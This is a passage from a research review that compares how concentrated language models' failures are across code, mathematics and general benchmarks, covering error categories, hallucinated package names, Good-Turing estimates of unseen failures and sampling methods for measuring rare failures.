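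This can be consistent with the poor transfer of MLIR filters between Qwen2.5 models, because the two studies worked at different levels of detail. Two models can share a failure category, such as giving operators the wrong number of inputs, but make the mistake with different operators. A filter for one operator's inputs would then not transfer between them.

Small and large models that carry out tasks on a computer's command line also overlap in their broad categories of failure. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. A GPT-5 judge checked a sample of each model's failed attempts for nine kinds of failure. Repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and weak checking of results were among the most frequent for all three models. Each of these appeared in a larger share of the small models' failed attempts,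 so the larger model's failures may be somewhat less concentrated. GLM-5.2 is also an imperfect proxy for the most capable models. It succeeded on 62.3% of the tasks in the harder of the study's two benchmarks, while the best systems reach 87.4%.

More specific patterns can change or disappear as models get larger. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave several models identical counting prompts. The 14B and 32B Qwen models were much less accurate when a list had an odd number of items. The gap was much smaller in the 72B model, and a 70B Llama model tended to count too low instead. In *FailureScope* (2026), the smaller open models failed every problem in a group of word problems about ages. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models failed at most 20% of that group, but 77% to 87% of a set of much harder tasks. A small model's errors on easy problems may be a poor guide to failures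 like those.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest model in the filter study, may have an unusual mix of errors even for TypeScript. More than half of its unfiltered answers failed with the same syntax error. But in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), syntax errors accounted for an average of only 9.0% and 4.9% of the TypeScript programs that failed to compile on two sets of problems. Qwen2.5-32B made no syntax errors in some of the tests, so filters for missing punctuation would do little for a model like that.

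Some evidence also suggests that scale affects how consistent errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models the same questions many times and measured how much of the models' error came from variation between attempts. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Inconsistent answers to one question can still belong to a single failure mode, so the result bears only indirectly on the top-three share. Still, it suggests that assuming errors become more concentrated in a few failure modes as models improve is risky.

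Filters might transfer better between frontier models than they did between these five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, more often choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. But two models can share hundreds of wrong answers that are otherwise unrelated, and no three filters would catch most of those.

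## Error counts in code, mathematics and general benchmarks

Researchers can also measure concentration by sorting a model's failures into named categories and counting how many fall into each. The top-three share is the share of failures in the three largest categories. This method needs no filters, so researchers can apply it to many more models and tasks than Kim and colleagues covered. It also tends to give higher shares, because a category can be broader than anything a simple filter could detect. For example, someone can read a program and put it under "wrong type of data" without having a rule that finds all such programs.

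### Compile and runtime errors in four languages

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed when run. Seven models wrote them in C++, Java, C and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. Four were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the others were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-120b.

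GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the failures into 15 categories of compile error and 16 of runtime error. Two experts had labelled 600 of the programs, and the model's labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

The table gives the three largest categories for each language when the models received a plain prompt. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

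| Language and stage | Errors | Largest | Second | Third | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++, compile | 6,706 | Missing import (56.6%) | Mismatched types (20.3%) | Undeclared function (6.8%) | 83.6% |
| C, compile | 6,850 | Missing import (35.5%) | Mismatched types (21.9%) | Undeclared function (16.8%) | 74.1% |
| Java, compile | 3,611 | Mismatched types (43.0%) | No public class (16.4%) | Undeclared variable (15.7%) | 75.0% |
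| Rust, compile | 12,942 | Mismatched types (43.4%) | Missing import (20.5%) | Ownership or lifetime (16.7%) | 80.6% |
| C++, runtime | 1,616 | Out of bounds (60.0%) | Out of memory (10.7%) | Recursion (8.0%) | 78.8% |
| C, runtime | 2,955 | Out of bounds (51.1%) | Out of memory (32.0%) | Numeric overflow (4.9%) | 88.0% |
| Java, runtime | 4,051 | Out of bounds (45.5%) | Wrong input handling (25.8%) | Recursion (14.3%) | 85.7% |
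| Rust, runtime | 5,700 | Numeric overflow (44.0%) | Out of bounds (28.1%) | Wrong input handling (22.2%) | 94.3% |

A missing import means the program uses part of a library without the line that loads it. An out-of-bounds error means the program tries to read or write before the start or past the end of a list. Ownership and lifetime errors break Rust's rules about which part of a program controls a piece of data and for how long.

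Nogueira and colleagues conclude that errors are concentrated in a small set of classes, and their counts support this for compile and runtime errors. In every row, the three most common classes account for at least 74% of errors. The share falls when rows are combined, because the most common classes differ between rows. Across all four languages, the top three classes account for 71% of compile errors, 79% of runtime errors, and 57% of the two kinds combined.

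The compile figures are shares of labels rather than programs, because one program can have several labels. Across both prompts in the study, 9,953 C++ programs failed to compile, and they received 12,615 compile labels. More than 56.6% of the failing C++ programs therefore had a missing import.

Some of the concentration comes from the languages rather than the models. C and C++ programs must import nearly everything, even the functions that print text, whereas Java and Rust load many common parts automatically. Numeric overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage, is the largest category of runtime error in Rust because Rust's debug mode checks for it and stops the program. Programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong number, so the same mistake can count as a runtime error in Rust and go unrecorded in C.

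The mix of errors also varies with the prompt and the difficulty of the problem. When the models had to reason step by step before writing C++, missing imports fell from 56.6% to 40.7% of compile errors, and the total number of errors fell by 12%. Across all four languages, missing imports made up 38.9% of compile errors on the easiest problems and 25.7% on the hardest.

The models also differ, most clearly in C++. Missing imports account for 51% to 57% of the compile errors of five models and 93.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. But gpt-oss-120b, a more recent model that Nogueira and colleagues added to the original six, had only one missing import among its 102 errors. A tool that added missing imports would therefore help a lot with every model except gpt-oss-120b, where it would have almost no effect.

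Runtime errors are more alike across models. In Java, the same three categories are the largest for all seven models and account for 81% to 92% of each model's runtime errors. One reason is that these categories are broad. "Out of bounds" describes how a program crashed, but the cause could be a loop that ran one step too far, a wrong formula for a position or an empty list that the code didn't handle. GPT-4.1-mini also tended to choose this label when a program crashed with little information about the cause. The overall trends stayed the same after the researchers adjusted the counts for such labelling mistakes.

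### What feedback corrects

After a failure, the models received the error and could try again, up to twice. The results show how many of these programs had other faults as well:

| Error | Error remained | Error gone, tests still failed | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Mismatched types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
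| Ownership or lifetime (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| No public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |

The models fixed about 80% of missing-import errors, but only about one in eight of the programs became correct. Feedback led to a correct program in at most 15.4% of cases for any category of compile error, and in 3.6% to 9.9% of cases for runtime errors, depending on the category. Some of the remaining failures may be new mistakes the models introduced while revising, but many programs probably had faulty logic from the start.

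Nogueira and colleagues leave out programs that run but give a wrong answer, and programs that run out of time, because these failures are harder to classify consistently. The high top-three shares therefore apply only to errors that a compiler or a crash reveals, and they don't show whether wrong answers are equally concentrated.

### The 86.35% figure for HumanEval

*Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that two error types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of failures in Python code. This older, often-cited figure does include wrong answers. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that language models' errors are repetitive.

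Wen and colleagues ran 14 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several versions of Code Llama, ten times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. The models solved an average of 44% of the problems. The best solved 63%, so these models were much weaker than today's. For each of the 12,837 failures, the researchers recorded the type of error Python reported. There were 8,171 AssertionErrors, 2,916 NameErrors and 739 SyntaxErrors, which together account for 92% of the failures.

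An AssertionError means only that a test failed. For example, a test might check that a function returns 24 for a certain list, and Python raises an AssertionError if it returns anything else. The model may have misread the problem, reversed a comparison, omitted a special case or left the function empty. Grouping all of these under AssertionError therefore gives little more information than labelling them "failed".

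NameErrors are somewhat more informative, but they also have several causes. The model may have called a function by the wrong name, forgotten an import, or written nothing, in which case the test calls a function that doesn't exist.

Apart from AssertionErrors, the three most common exceptions are NameError, SyntaxError and ValueError (raised when a function gets a value of the right type that it can't use). Together they account for 31% of all failures. The AssertionErrors could come mostly from a few causes or be spread over hundreds, and the exception type doesn't show which.

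The 86.35% figure implies little about how easily the failures can be fixed. The researchers identified 19 causes and judged that simple rules could fix three of them: missing imports, inconsistent indentation, and extra functions that the model kept writing until it reached its length limit. Their tool for these three causes repaired 17.1% of the failures. They judged that no general rule would fix ordinary test failures, because each fix requires understanding the particular problem.

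Assertion errors are also harder for models to repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that, on HumanEval, models given an error message repaired about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of assertion errors. On MBPP, a set of shorter problems, they repaired 63% of assertion errors. A failed test gives little information about what went wrong, unlike a message that names an undefined variable.

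The order of the two leading error types seems to hold beyond the original study. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) used harder problems, in which a model has to write a function and then use it to solve a second task. AssertionErrors were again the most common error for every model, and NameErrors were also a major source of failures. This only confirms that models' code often runs but gives wrong answers.

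### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to read wrong answers and identify why they were wrong. ErrorMap is their method for sorting errors, and ErrorAtlas is the set of categories they obtained by applying it to 83 models and 35 datasets. The datasets cover science questions, mathematics, medical summaries, tables, code and the use of software tools, among other tasks.

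They took about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or about 7,000 in total. The model gpt-oss-120b then analysed them as follows:

1. It reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement.
3. It identifies the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words, such as "Incomplete solution set".
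4. It reads the labels in batches and groups them into categories, revising the categories as new batches arrive.
5. It assigns each label to one category. It can then repeat the grouping within a category to create subcategories.

ErrorMap records only the first major error in each failure because later mistakes often follow from it. Each failure therefore counts once, unlike the compile errors above. The analysis produced 17 categories, and the study's appendix lists their shares. The largest is "missing required element", with 15.56% of failures, followed by misinterpreted specifications (11.5%), logical reasoning errors (9.09%), incorrect identification (8.98%) and computation errors (8.45%).

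The three largest of the 17 categories account for 36% of the failures, and it takes the five largest to pass half. If all 17 were equal, any three would account for 18%, so the failures are somewhat clustered. But the top three would account for 53% if the categories followed the same pattern as word frequencies and city sizes.

Arbuzov and colleagues nevertheless describe ErrorAtlas as "heavily concentrated in the head". The shares don't support this for the top three. Nor does the formula that the same researchers use for planning, which estimates the share of the m largest out of C categories as

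ln m / ln C

For the top three of 17, this gives ln 3 / ln 17, or 39%, which is close to the actual 36%. By either figure, most failures fall outside the top three.

Even the largest category contains different kinds of mistakes. In one example, a Gemini model found all three solutions to an equation but gave only one in its final answer. In another, GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains, and it named the active ingredient and described its medical use but did not list the inactive ingredients. Both answers are incomplete, but a filter that caught one would be unlikely to catch the other. The 15.56% is therefore an upper limit on what a fix for just one of these mistakes could achieve.

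The errors look more concentrated in a few categories when the tasks are more alike. The study lists 2,744 errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks of difficult questions. Logical reasoning errors make up 35% of them, and the top three categories (logical reasoning, computation and incorrect identification) make up 68%. Pooling these benchmarks with medical summaries and tool use adds other kinds of failure and lowers each category's share. A developer with a single application might see more concentration than the overall figures suggest.

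These numbers are approximate because parts of the study disagree. The table for the three benchmarks lists 947 logical reasoning errors, but 9.09% of the whole sample would be about 640, so the two tables can't describe the same set of failures. The main text also ranks logical reasoning errors first by frequency, while the appendix ranks them third.

The check on the categories was fairly lenient. A second model was given each sampled error with its assigned category and another chosen at random, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. Using the most similar category as the alternative would have been a harder test, since "incomplete reasoning" is easier to confuse with "logical reasoning error" than with "unit conversion error".

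### Mathematics and agents

*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models on four datasets of problems, from elementary school to college level. GPT-4o described the errors in each solution, often more than one, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 39 categories.

More capable models had errors spread more evenly across categories. Misunderstanding the problem's requirements accounted for 11.93% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but 4.83% of o1-mini's. In the Llama 3.1 family, this share fell from 13.56% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 8.58% in the 405-billion-parameter one. Other categories appeared only in stronger models, such as failing to analyse boundary conditions, which made up 2.33% of GPT-4o's errors and none of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Sun and colleagues conclude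 that larger models have more balanced errors and fewer prominent weaknesses. These models are now old, so the results show a trend but not how concentrated errors are in current models.

They also tested whether warnings about past errors would help. For each new problem, they added descriptions of errors on related topics to the prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the MATH dataset from 51.9% to 78.2%, although some of the descriptions came from errors on the same dataset. Newer Qwen3 models, which had contributed no errors, gained 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. A fixed set of error examples lowered accuracy. The useful warnings seem to vary from problem to problem, whereas a fixed list might have been enough if a few mistakes dominated.

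Written proofs lead to a similar conclusion. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) tested models on 200 proof problems and used another language model to grade the proofs. The frequent failures were errors in single steps, vague arguments, premises that don't exist and incomplete proofs. Prompting the models to check for these failures didn't resolve them.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues as further evidence that failures recur, here in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. But a short list of categories doesn't show how the failures are distributed among them. Agent failures are also harder to count by category because one attempt can go wrong in several ways, as in the study of command-line agents by Suvarna and colleagues.

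### Groups of questions with high error rates

Errors can also be concentrated in certain kinds of question, even if the mistakes themselves vary. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of questions that users could learn to avoid giving to a model. They measured each group's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that occur in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three.

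One of their datasets, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 educational standards, such as a specific fractions skill. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards met the cutoff and covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one did, and it covered 11.2%. These shares are large for so few standards, but still less than half. The researchers excluded one standard as an outlier because accuracy on it was zero, and including it would have raised the coverage.

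High coverage can also be uninformative. In the mathematics part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, every subject met the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the groups covered 100% of its errors. The model was poor at mathematics in general, and the only advice for users would be to avoid using it for mathematics at all. In the health part, two subjects met the cutoff and covered 36.7% of the errors.

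Finding such groups automatically is harder than confirming them. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods, given a model's wrong answers, could rediscover the groups that met the cutoff. The results were mixed, so a developer might miss a concentration of errors unless the data already have suitable labels.

### Comparing the counts

The table below compares the counts that sort failures by the kind of mistake. The top three categories contain most of the counted failures in four of the six rows, but for different reasons. The two rows from Nogueira and colleagues leave out wrong answers, the first row from Wen and colleagues puts nearly all wrong answers in one category, and the last row covers three similar benchmarks. The count with the widest range of tasks has a top-three share of 36%, close to the 37% average for Kim and colleagues' filters. This is probably a coincidence,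 since the categories are much broader than the filters and combine failures from many tasks.

| Count | Failures sorted | Categories | Largest category | Top one | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues, compile errors | 30,109 labels from 7 models | 15 | Mismatched types | 33% | 71% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, runtime errors | 14,322 from 7 models | 16 | Out of bounds | 41% | 79% |
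| Wen and colleagues, all exception types | 12,837 from 14 models | 14 | AssertionError | 64% | 92% |
| Wen and colleagues, AssertionErrors left unsorted | 12,837 from 14 models | 13 | NameError | 23% | 31% |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, 35 datasets | About 7,000 from 83 models | 17 | Missing required element | 16% | 36% |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, three reasoning benchmarks | 2,744 | 17 | Logical reasoning error | 35% | 68% |

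## How the answer depends on the way failures are grouped

Each of these counts depends on how someone grouped the failures, and the grouping alone can determine the answer. Merging two categories raises the top-three share or leaves it unchanged, and splitting a category lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The three largest of C categories contain at least 3/C of the failures, so with five categories the top three contain at least 60%, even if all five are equally common.

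Five is a realistic number of categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues got five when they applied ErrorMap to one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, compared with 17 for 35 datasets. In the paper that introduced MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's mistakes were also sorted by hand into five groups. Reasoning errors made up 39% of those mistakes, missing knowledge 35% and calculation errors 12%, so the three largest groups accounted for 86%.

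### Invented software packages

Programmers install much of their code as packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, an error known as package hallucination. This is a security risk because anyone with an e-mail address can register the unused name and upload malicious code, which the next user who follows the model's advice will install.

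*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. These errors count as one failure mode if they are grouped by type, but as 205,474 if they are grouped by the name of the nonexistent package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 81% of those names were each produced by only one of the models.

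Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. The models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of them appeared in the answers of all five. The shares and averages below are calculated from Churilov's counts.

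| Group of invented names | Names | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,282 | 6,363 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 42% | 26 |
| Invented by all five, and one character away from a real package | 54 | 1,571 | 25% | 29 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 58% | 1.7 |

Each model answered each prompt once, so a name with 26 mentions recurred across prompts or models. Most names did not recur much. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, mentioned 605 invented names a total of 1,098 times, an average of fewer than two mentions per name.

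Churilov doesn't give a count for each name, but the totals rule out a majority for any three of them. Every shared name has at least five mentions, one from each model, and 128 other names have at least four. Even the most uneven split that fits these minimums and Churilov's totals for each category would give the top three names just under 50%. The real share is probably much lower, since three names each ten times as common as the average shared name would make up only 12%.

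So the same errors all belong to one class but involve many different names. The more useful grouping depends on the fix. A block list has to include each name separately, and one with all 104 shared names would catch 42% of the invented mentions. A check against the registry handles every invented name the same way, whether it runs on the finished answer or, as in *PackMonitor* (2026), while the model is writing.

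Failures can also be grouped by cause, which falls between these two extremes. Churilov suggests that models share some invented names because tutorials in their training data call a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it. Other names come from extending a naming convention too far. For example, @ember/service looks like an npm package, but the Ember project provides that module only inside its main package. If these explanations are right, a few causes could account for many of the 104 names, although Churilov did not sort the names by cause.

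### Which names count as invented

Even before failures are grouped, their number depends on what a check counts as an invented package. Some modules come with Python, so they are absent from the package registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python hallucination rate of 24.7% for eight models when the check recognises these modules, and 32.3% when it counts them as invented.

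A similar problem can make failures look concentrated when they aren't. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested two Llama models with a detector that looks up each package on PyPI, then classifies the ones that exist using details such as the number of maintainers. The detector flagged 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated, but 90 of those existed on PyPI. Three names (pil, faiss and tabula) accounted for 50 of those 90 flags, or 56%.

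But pil alone accounted for 36 flags. The detector reads import statements, and "import PIL" is the correct way to load Pillow, a real image-processing package. A different package is registered as pil, so the detector checked that one instead. Many of the 36 flags were probably for correct code. Without pil, the top three names would account for only 16 of the remaining 54 flags, or 30%.

Churilov avoids most such cases by accepting a name that appears only in import statements if it belongs to a real package. This rule removed 144 to 207 mentions per model.

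### Events, categories, modes and interventions

Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can count failures. The package errors fit them as follows:

| Level | Meaning | Package example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure events | Individual errors | 6,363 mentions of packages that don't exist |
| Named categories | Labels that researchers choose | "Package hallucination", or each of the 2,282 names |
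| Underlying modes | The real clusters of failures, which the labels approximate | Using a module's name as a package name |
| Interventions | Fixes, each of which may cover several categories | Looking up each name in the registry |

A theory of failures should be about the underlying modes, but nobody can observe them directly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore count named categories as a rough proxy. They consider this cautious because one intervention often covers several categories. For example, giving a model the ability to run Python code should reduce its mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, simple counting and dates.

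A single category can also contain failures that need different fixes. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the ErrorAtlas category "missing required element" into structural omissions, which constrained decoding can prevent, and omissions of meaning, which it can't. The category of AssertionErrors is even broader, since a failed test can have almost any cause. Therefore, the number of named categories can be higher or lower than the number of fixes a developer needs.

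### How quickly new categories appear

If a developer has found 17 kinds of failure, how many more failures would it take to find another five? Arbuzov and colleagues answer this for what they call a deployment patch, meaning a fixed use of a model in which the types of request, the tools, the rules and the standard for an acceptable answer stay the same. They assume that the number of known categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of observed failures:

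C(T) ≤ A + σ ln T

Here C(T) is the number of categories found after T failures, A is a constant that is zero or more, and σ sets the speed of discovery. Growth stops once the developer has found every category the patch can produce. Arbuzov and colleagues call this an empirical postulate, not a theorem.

The main alternative is Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer:

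C(T) ≈ K · T^b

where K is a constant and b is usually between 0.4 and 0.6 for words. Under this law, the number of categories grows as a power of the number of failures, which is eventually much faster than a logarithm. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that if failure modes have the same frequency pattern as words, Heaps' law follows and logarithmic growth does not. That counts somewhat against their postulate, because the top shares of the MLIR filters were close to that pattern.

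To find the cost of new categories under the postulate, suppose that C(T) is exactly at its limit. Solving for T gives

T = exp((C − A) / σ)

Finding d more categories then multiplies the required number of failures by exp(d/σ), whatever A is. Arbuzov and colleagues use σ = 1.85, so finding five more categories takes exp(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures. Under Heaps' law, the number of failures grows by a factor of ((C + d)/C)^(1/b), which depends on C, the number of categories the developer already has. The table starts from 17 categories and includes b = 0.24, the lowest value that Arbuzov and colleagues consider for language-model failures.

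| New total | Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | Heaps' law, b = 0.5 | Heaps' law, b = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 categories | 15 times as many failures | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 27 categories | 222 times | 2.5 times | 6.9 times |

If the logarithmic law holds, searching for rare failures soon becomes impractical for a developer, whereas under Heaps' law a sample a few times larger would find several more.

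The factor of 15 also holds only if the number of categories stays close to the limit. The postulate gives only the smallest T at which a given number of categories is possible. If a developer has found far fewer categories than the limit allows, the next five could appear after only a few more failures.

### Three end points and no discovery curve

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate σ from three published sets of categories. They set A to zero and divide each number of categories by the logarithm of the number of failures. For ErrorAtlas, they use 17 categories and 10,000 failures, and 17/ln 10,000 is 1.85. But some of their inputs differ from the counts in the original studies:

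| Source of the failures | Inputs used for σ | Their σ | Original counts | σ from the original counts | Cost of five more categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorAtlas | 17 categories, at least 10,000 failures | 1.85 | 17 categories, 7,049 failures | 1.92 | 14 times |
| HumanEval | 8–12 categories, a similar number of failures | 0.87–1.30 | 14 exception types, 12,837 failures | 1.48 | 29 times |
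| Mathematics problems | 15–20 categories, about 300,000 failures | 1.2–1.6 | 39 categories, 304,865 failures | 3.09 | 5 times |

The correction for ErrorAtlas makes little difference. The correction for mathematics makes a large difference, because it puts σ well above the range of 0.87 to 1.85 that Arbuzov and colleagues give, and five more categories then require 5 times as many failures instead of 15 times as many.

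A more basic problem is that σ depends on how finely researchers divide the failures. The 6,363 mentions of invented packages give a σ of 0.11 when counted as one category and 261 when divided into 2,282 names. At a σ of 261, finding five more names would take only 2% more failures. Arbuzov and colleagues would presumably reject both groupings as poor guides to the number of fixes, but their formula doesn't specify the right one.

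ErrorAtlas is also a poor test of how quickly rare categories appear, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out rare and uninformative categories. About 5% of the failures they analysed fell outside the 17 categories. Leaving these out matters little for describing common errors, but newly discovered categories are usually rare at first. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found broadly similar categories with a larger and a smaller sample, which could mean that they had found nearly all the common ones. However, a model that has to produce a short list of broad categories may give a similar list for almost any sample.

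Testing the postulate would require a discovery curve, which shows how the number of failure categories grows with sample size. Researchers would fix the rules for grouping failures, draw samples of increasing size from one deployment and count the categories in each. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has published such a curve for any set of language-model failures. Three end points from different tasks, each with its own grouping rules, can't replace the curve, because both laws can pass through a single point.

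Churilov's data allow a rough comparison for package names. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605 distinct names in 1,098 mentions of invented packages, while all five models together produced 2,282 in 6,363. With A at zero, logarithmic growth from Haiku's figures would predict about 760 names for the larger sample. Reaching 2,282 under Heaps' law would require a b of about 0.76, so names accumulated faster than words usually do. But the additional mentions came from other models, each with its own tendencies, so more answers from Haiku would probably have added new names more slowly.

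### Estimating what the sample missed

Even without a discovery curve, a developer can estimate how many of the next failures will be of an unfamiliar kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

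unseen mass ≈ f₁ / N

where N is the number of failures in the sample and f₁ is the number of modes that appear exactly once. The unseen mass is the chance that the next failure belongs to a mode that isn't in the sample. If 12 modes appear once in a sample of 200 failures, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because each failure in the sample can be treated as if it were new and compared with the other 199. Its mode is missing from them only if that mode appeared once in the sample. This is true of 12 of the 200 failures, so the next failure should have a new mode about 6% of the time. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/N.

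A single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the modes are. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is 36 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit on the true unseen mass is 42%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,000 failures. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. If the count of 12 varies by chance as counts of rare events usually do, the margin is about 3 or 4 points.

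The estimate also depends on the grouping. As a single category, invented packages have no unseen mass, because the category is already in the sample. As names, they have quite a lot. From Churilov's totals, at least 948 of the 2,282 names must have appeared only once, since there aren't enough mentions for more of them to have appeared twice. That puts the unseen mass at 15% or more, so at least one in seven new mentions would be of a name missing from even a complete block list. (The estimate treats mentions as independent, although several can come from one answer.)

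An unseen mass of 6% could be a single fairly common mode or hundreds of very rare ones. Chao's lower bound, a related method described in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), estimates the minimum number of missing modes as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of modes that appear exactly once and exactly twice. If 12 modes appear once and 6 appear twice, at least 12 are probably missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* itself applies the Good-Turing idea both to situations a system has never encountered and to those it has encountered too few times for anyone to know how reliable it is.

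None of these estimates measures how harmful the unseen failures are. They also depend on future requests resembling those in the sample, so they can miss failures that appear only when people start using the model differently.

### Measuring failures that almost never happen

Good-Turing estimates need a sample of failures, and a reliable model takes a long time to produce one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, who are a different group from the one behind PALLA, calculate the cost. If a model fails with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate after n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a small p, a standard error of ε therefore requires about

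n ≈ p / ε²

attempts. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error of 1 in a million, this is 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or 10 million attempts. They would produce about 100 failures. Estimating a top-three share to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 failures, which at this rate means 40 million attempts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 problems from each template. They asked each model the same question many times and recorded a failure if the majority answer was wrong. In some templates, one value caused most of the failures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of failures in one template occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In another, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a third, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when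 a ratio included one cup of water, because the model wrongly converted the cup into teaspoons.

These shares are high partly because of how the researchers counted. Taking a majority answer removes mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, and the remaining failures are more concentrated. Each share also applies to a single template. A list of the worst values for every template would be longer, and failures were not always concentrated in a few values. In another template, Gemini's failures were spread much more evenly. The researchers also left out model-template pairs with too few failures to study.

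They use the concentration to choose which problems to test:

1. Start by drawing every name and number in the template with equal probability.
2. Give the resulting problems to the model and record the failures.
3. Make the values that occur in the failures more likely, and draw new problems.
4. Repeat this several times, then estimate the failure rate from a final sample.

The final sample contains far too many difficult problems, so the researchers weight each failure by P/Q, where P is the problem's original probability and Q is its probability in the new sample. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of problems sampled. If a problem was 50 times as likely to be sampled as it was originally, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The researchers also draw some problems from the original distribution, which keeps any weight from becoming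 too large.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling for the same precision, which would reduce 10 million attempts to about 64,000. The reduction grows as failures become more concentrated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, it rose from 3.7-fold with a majority of 4 answers to 16.4-fold with a majority of 16.

The method also needs some early failures, because it can't learn anything until the model fails. It adjusts each name or number separately, so it would be less effective for failures that occur only with a particular combination of values. It therefore helps most when a few inputs cause most of the failures, and much less when failures are rare and scattered.

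## Whether harmful outputs are concentrated too

Most of the counts so far cover outputs that failed an automatic check, such as a compiler or an answer key. Few harms can be checked this way, but Kim and colleagues used a leak detector in their summary task and found that names made up most of the leaks from every model. For most other harms, researchers group outputs by subject, such as violent crime or self-harm. Each subject's share then depends on who judges the outputs and what people ask the model for.

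### Judging harm without a compiler

AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced it, contractors wrote 1,000 prompts per hazard for each of the benchmark's two prompt sets, in the style of malicious or vulnerable users. A group of language models judges responses against a written standard that defines what is unacceptable for each hazard.

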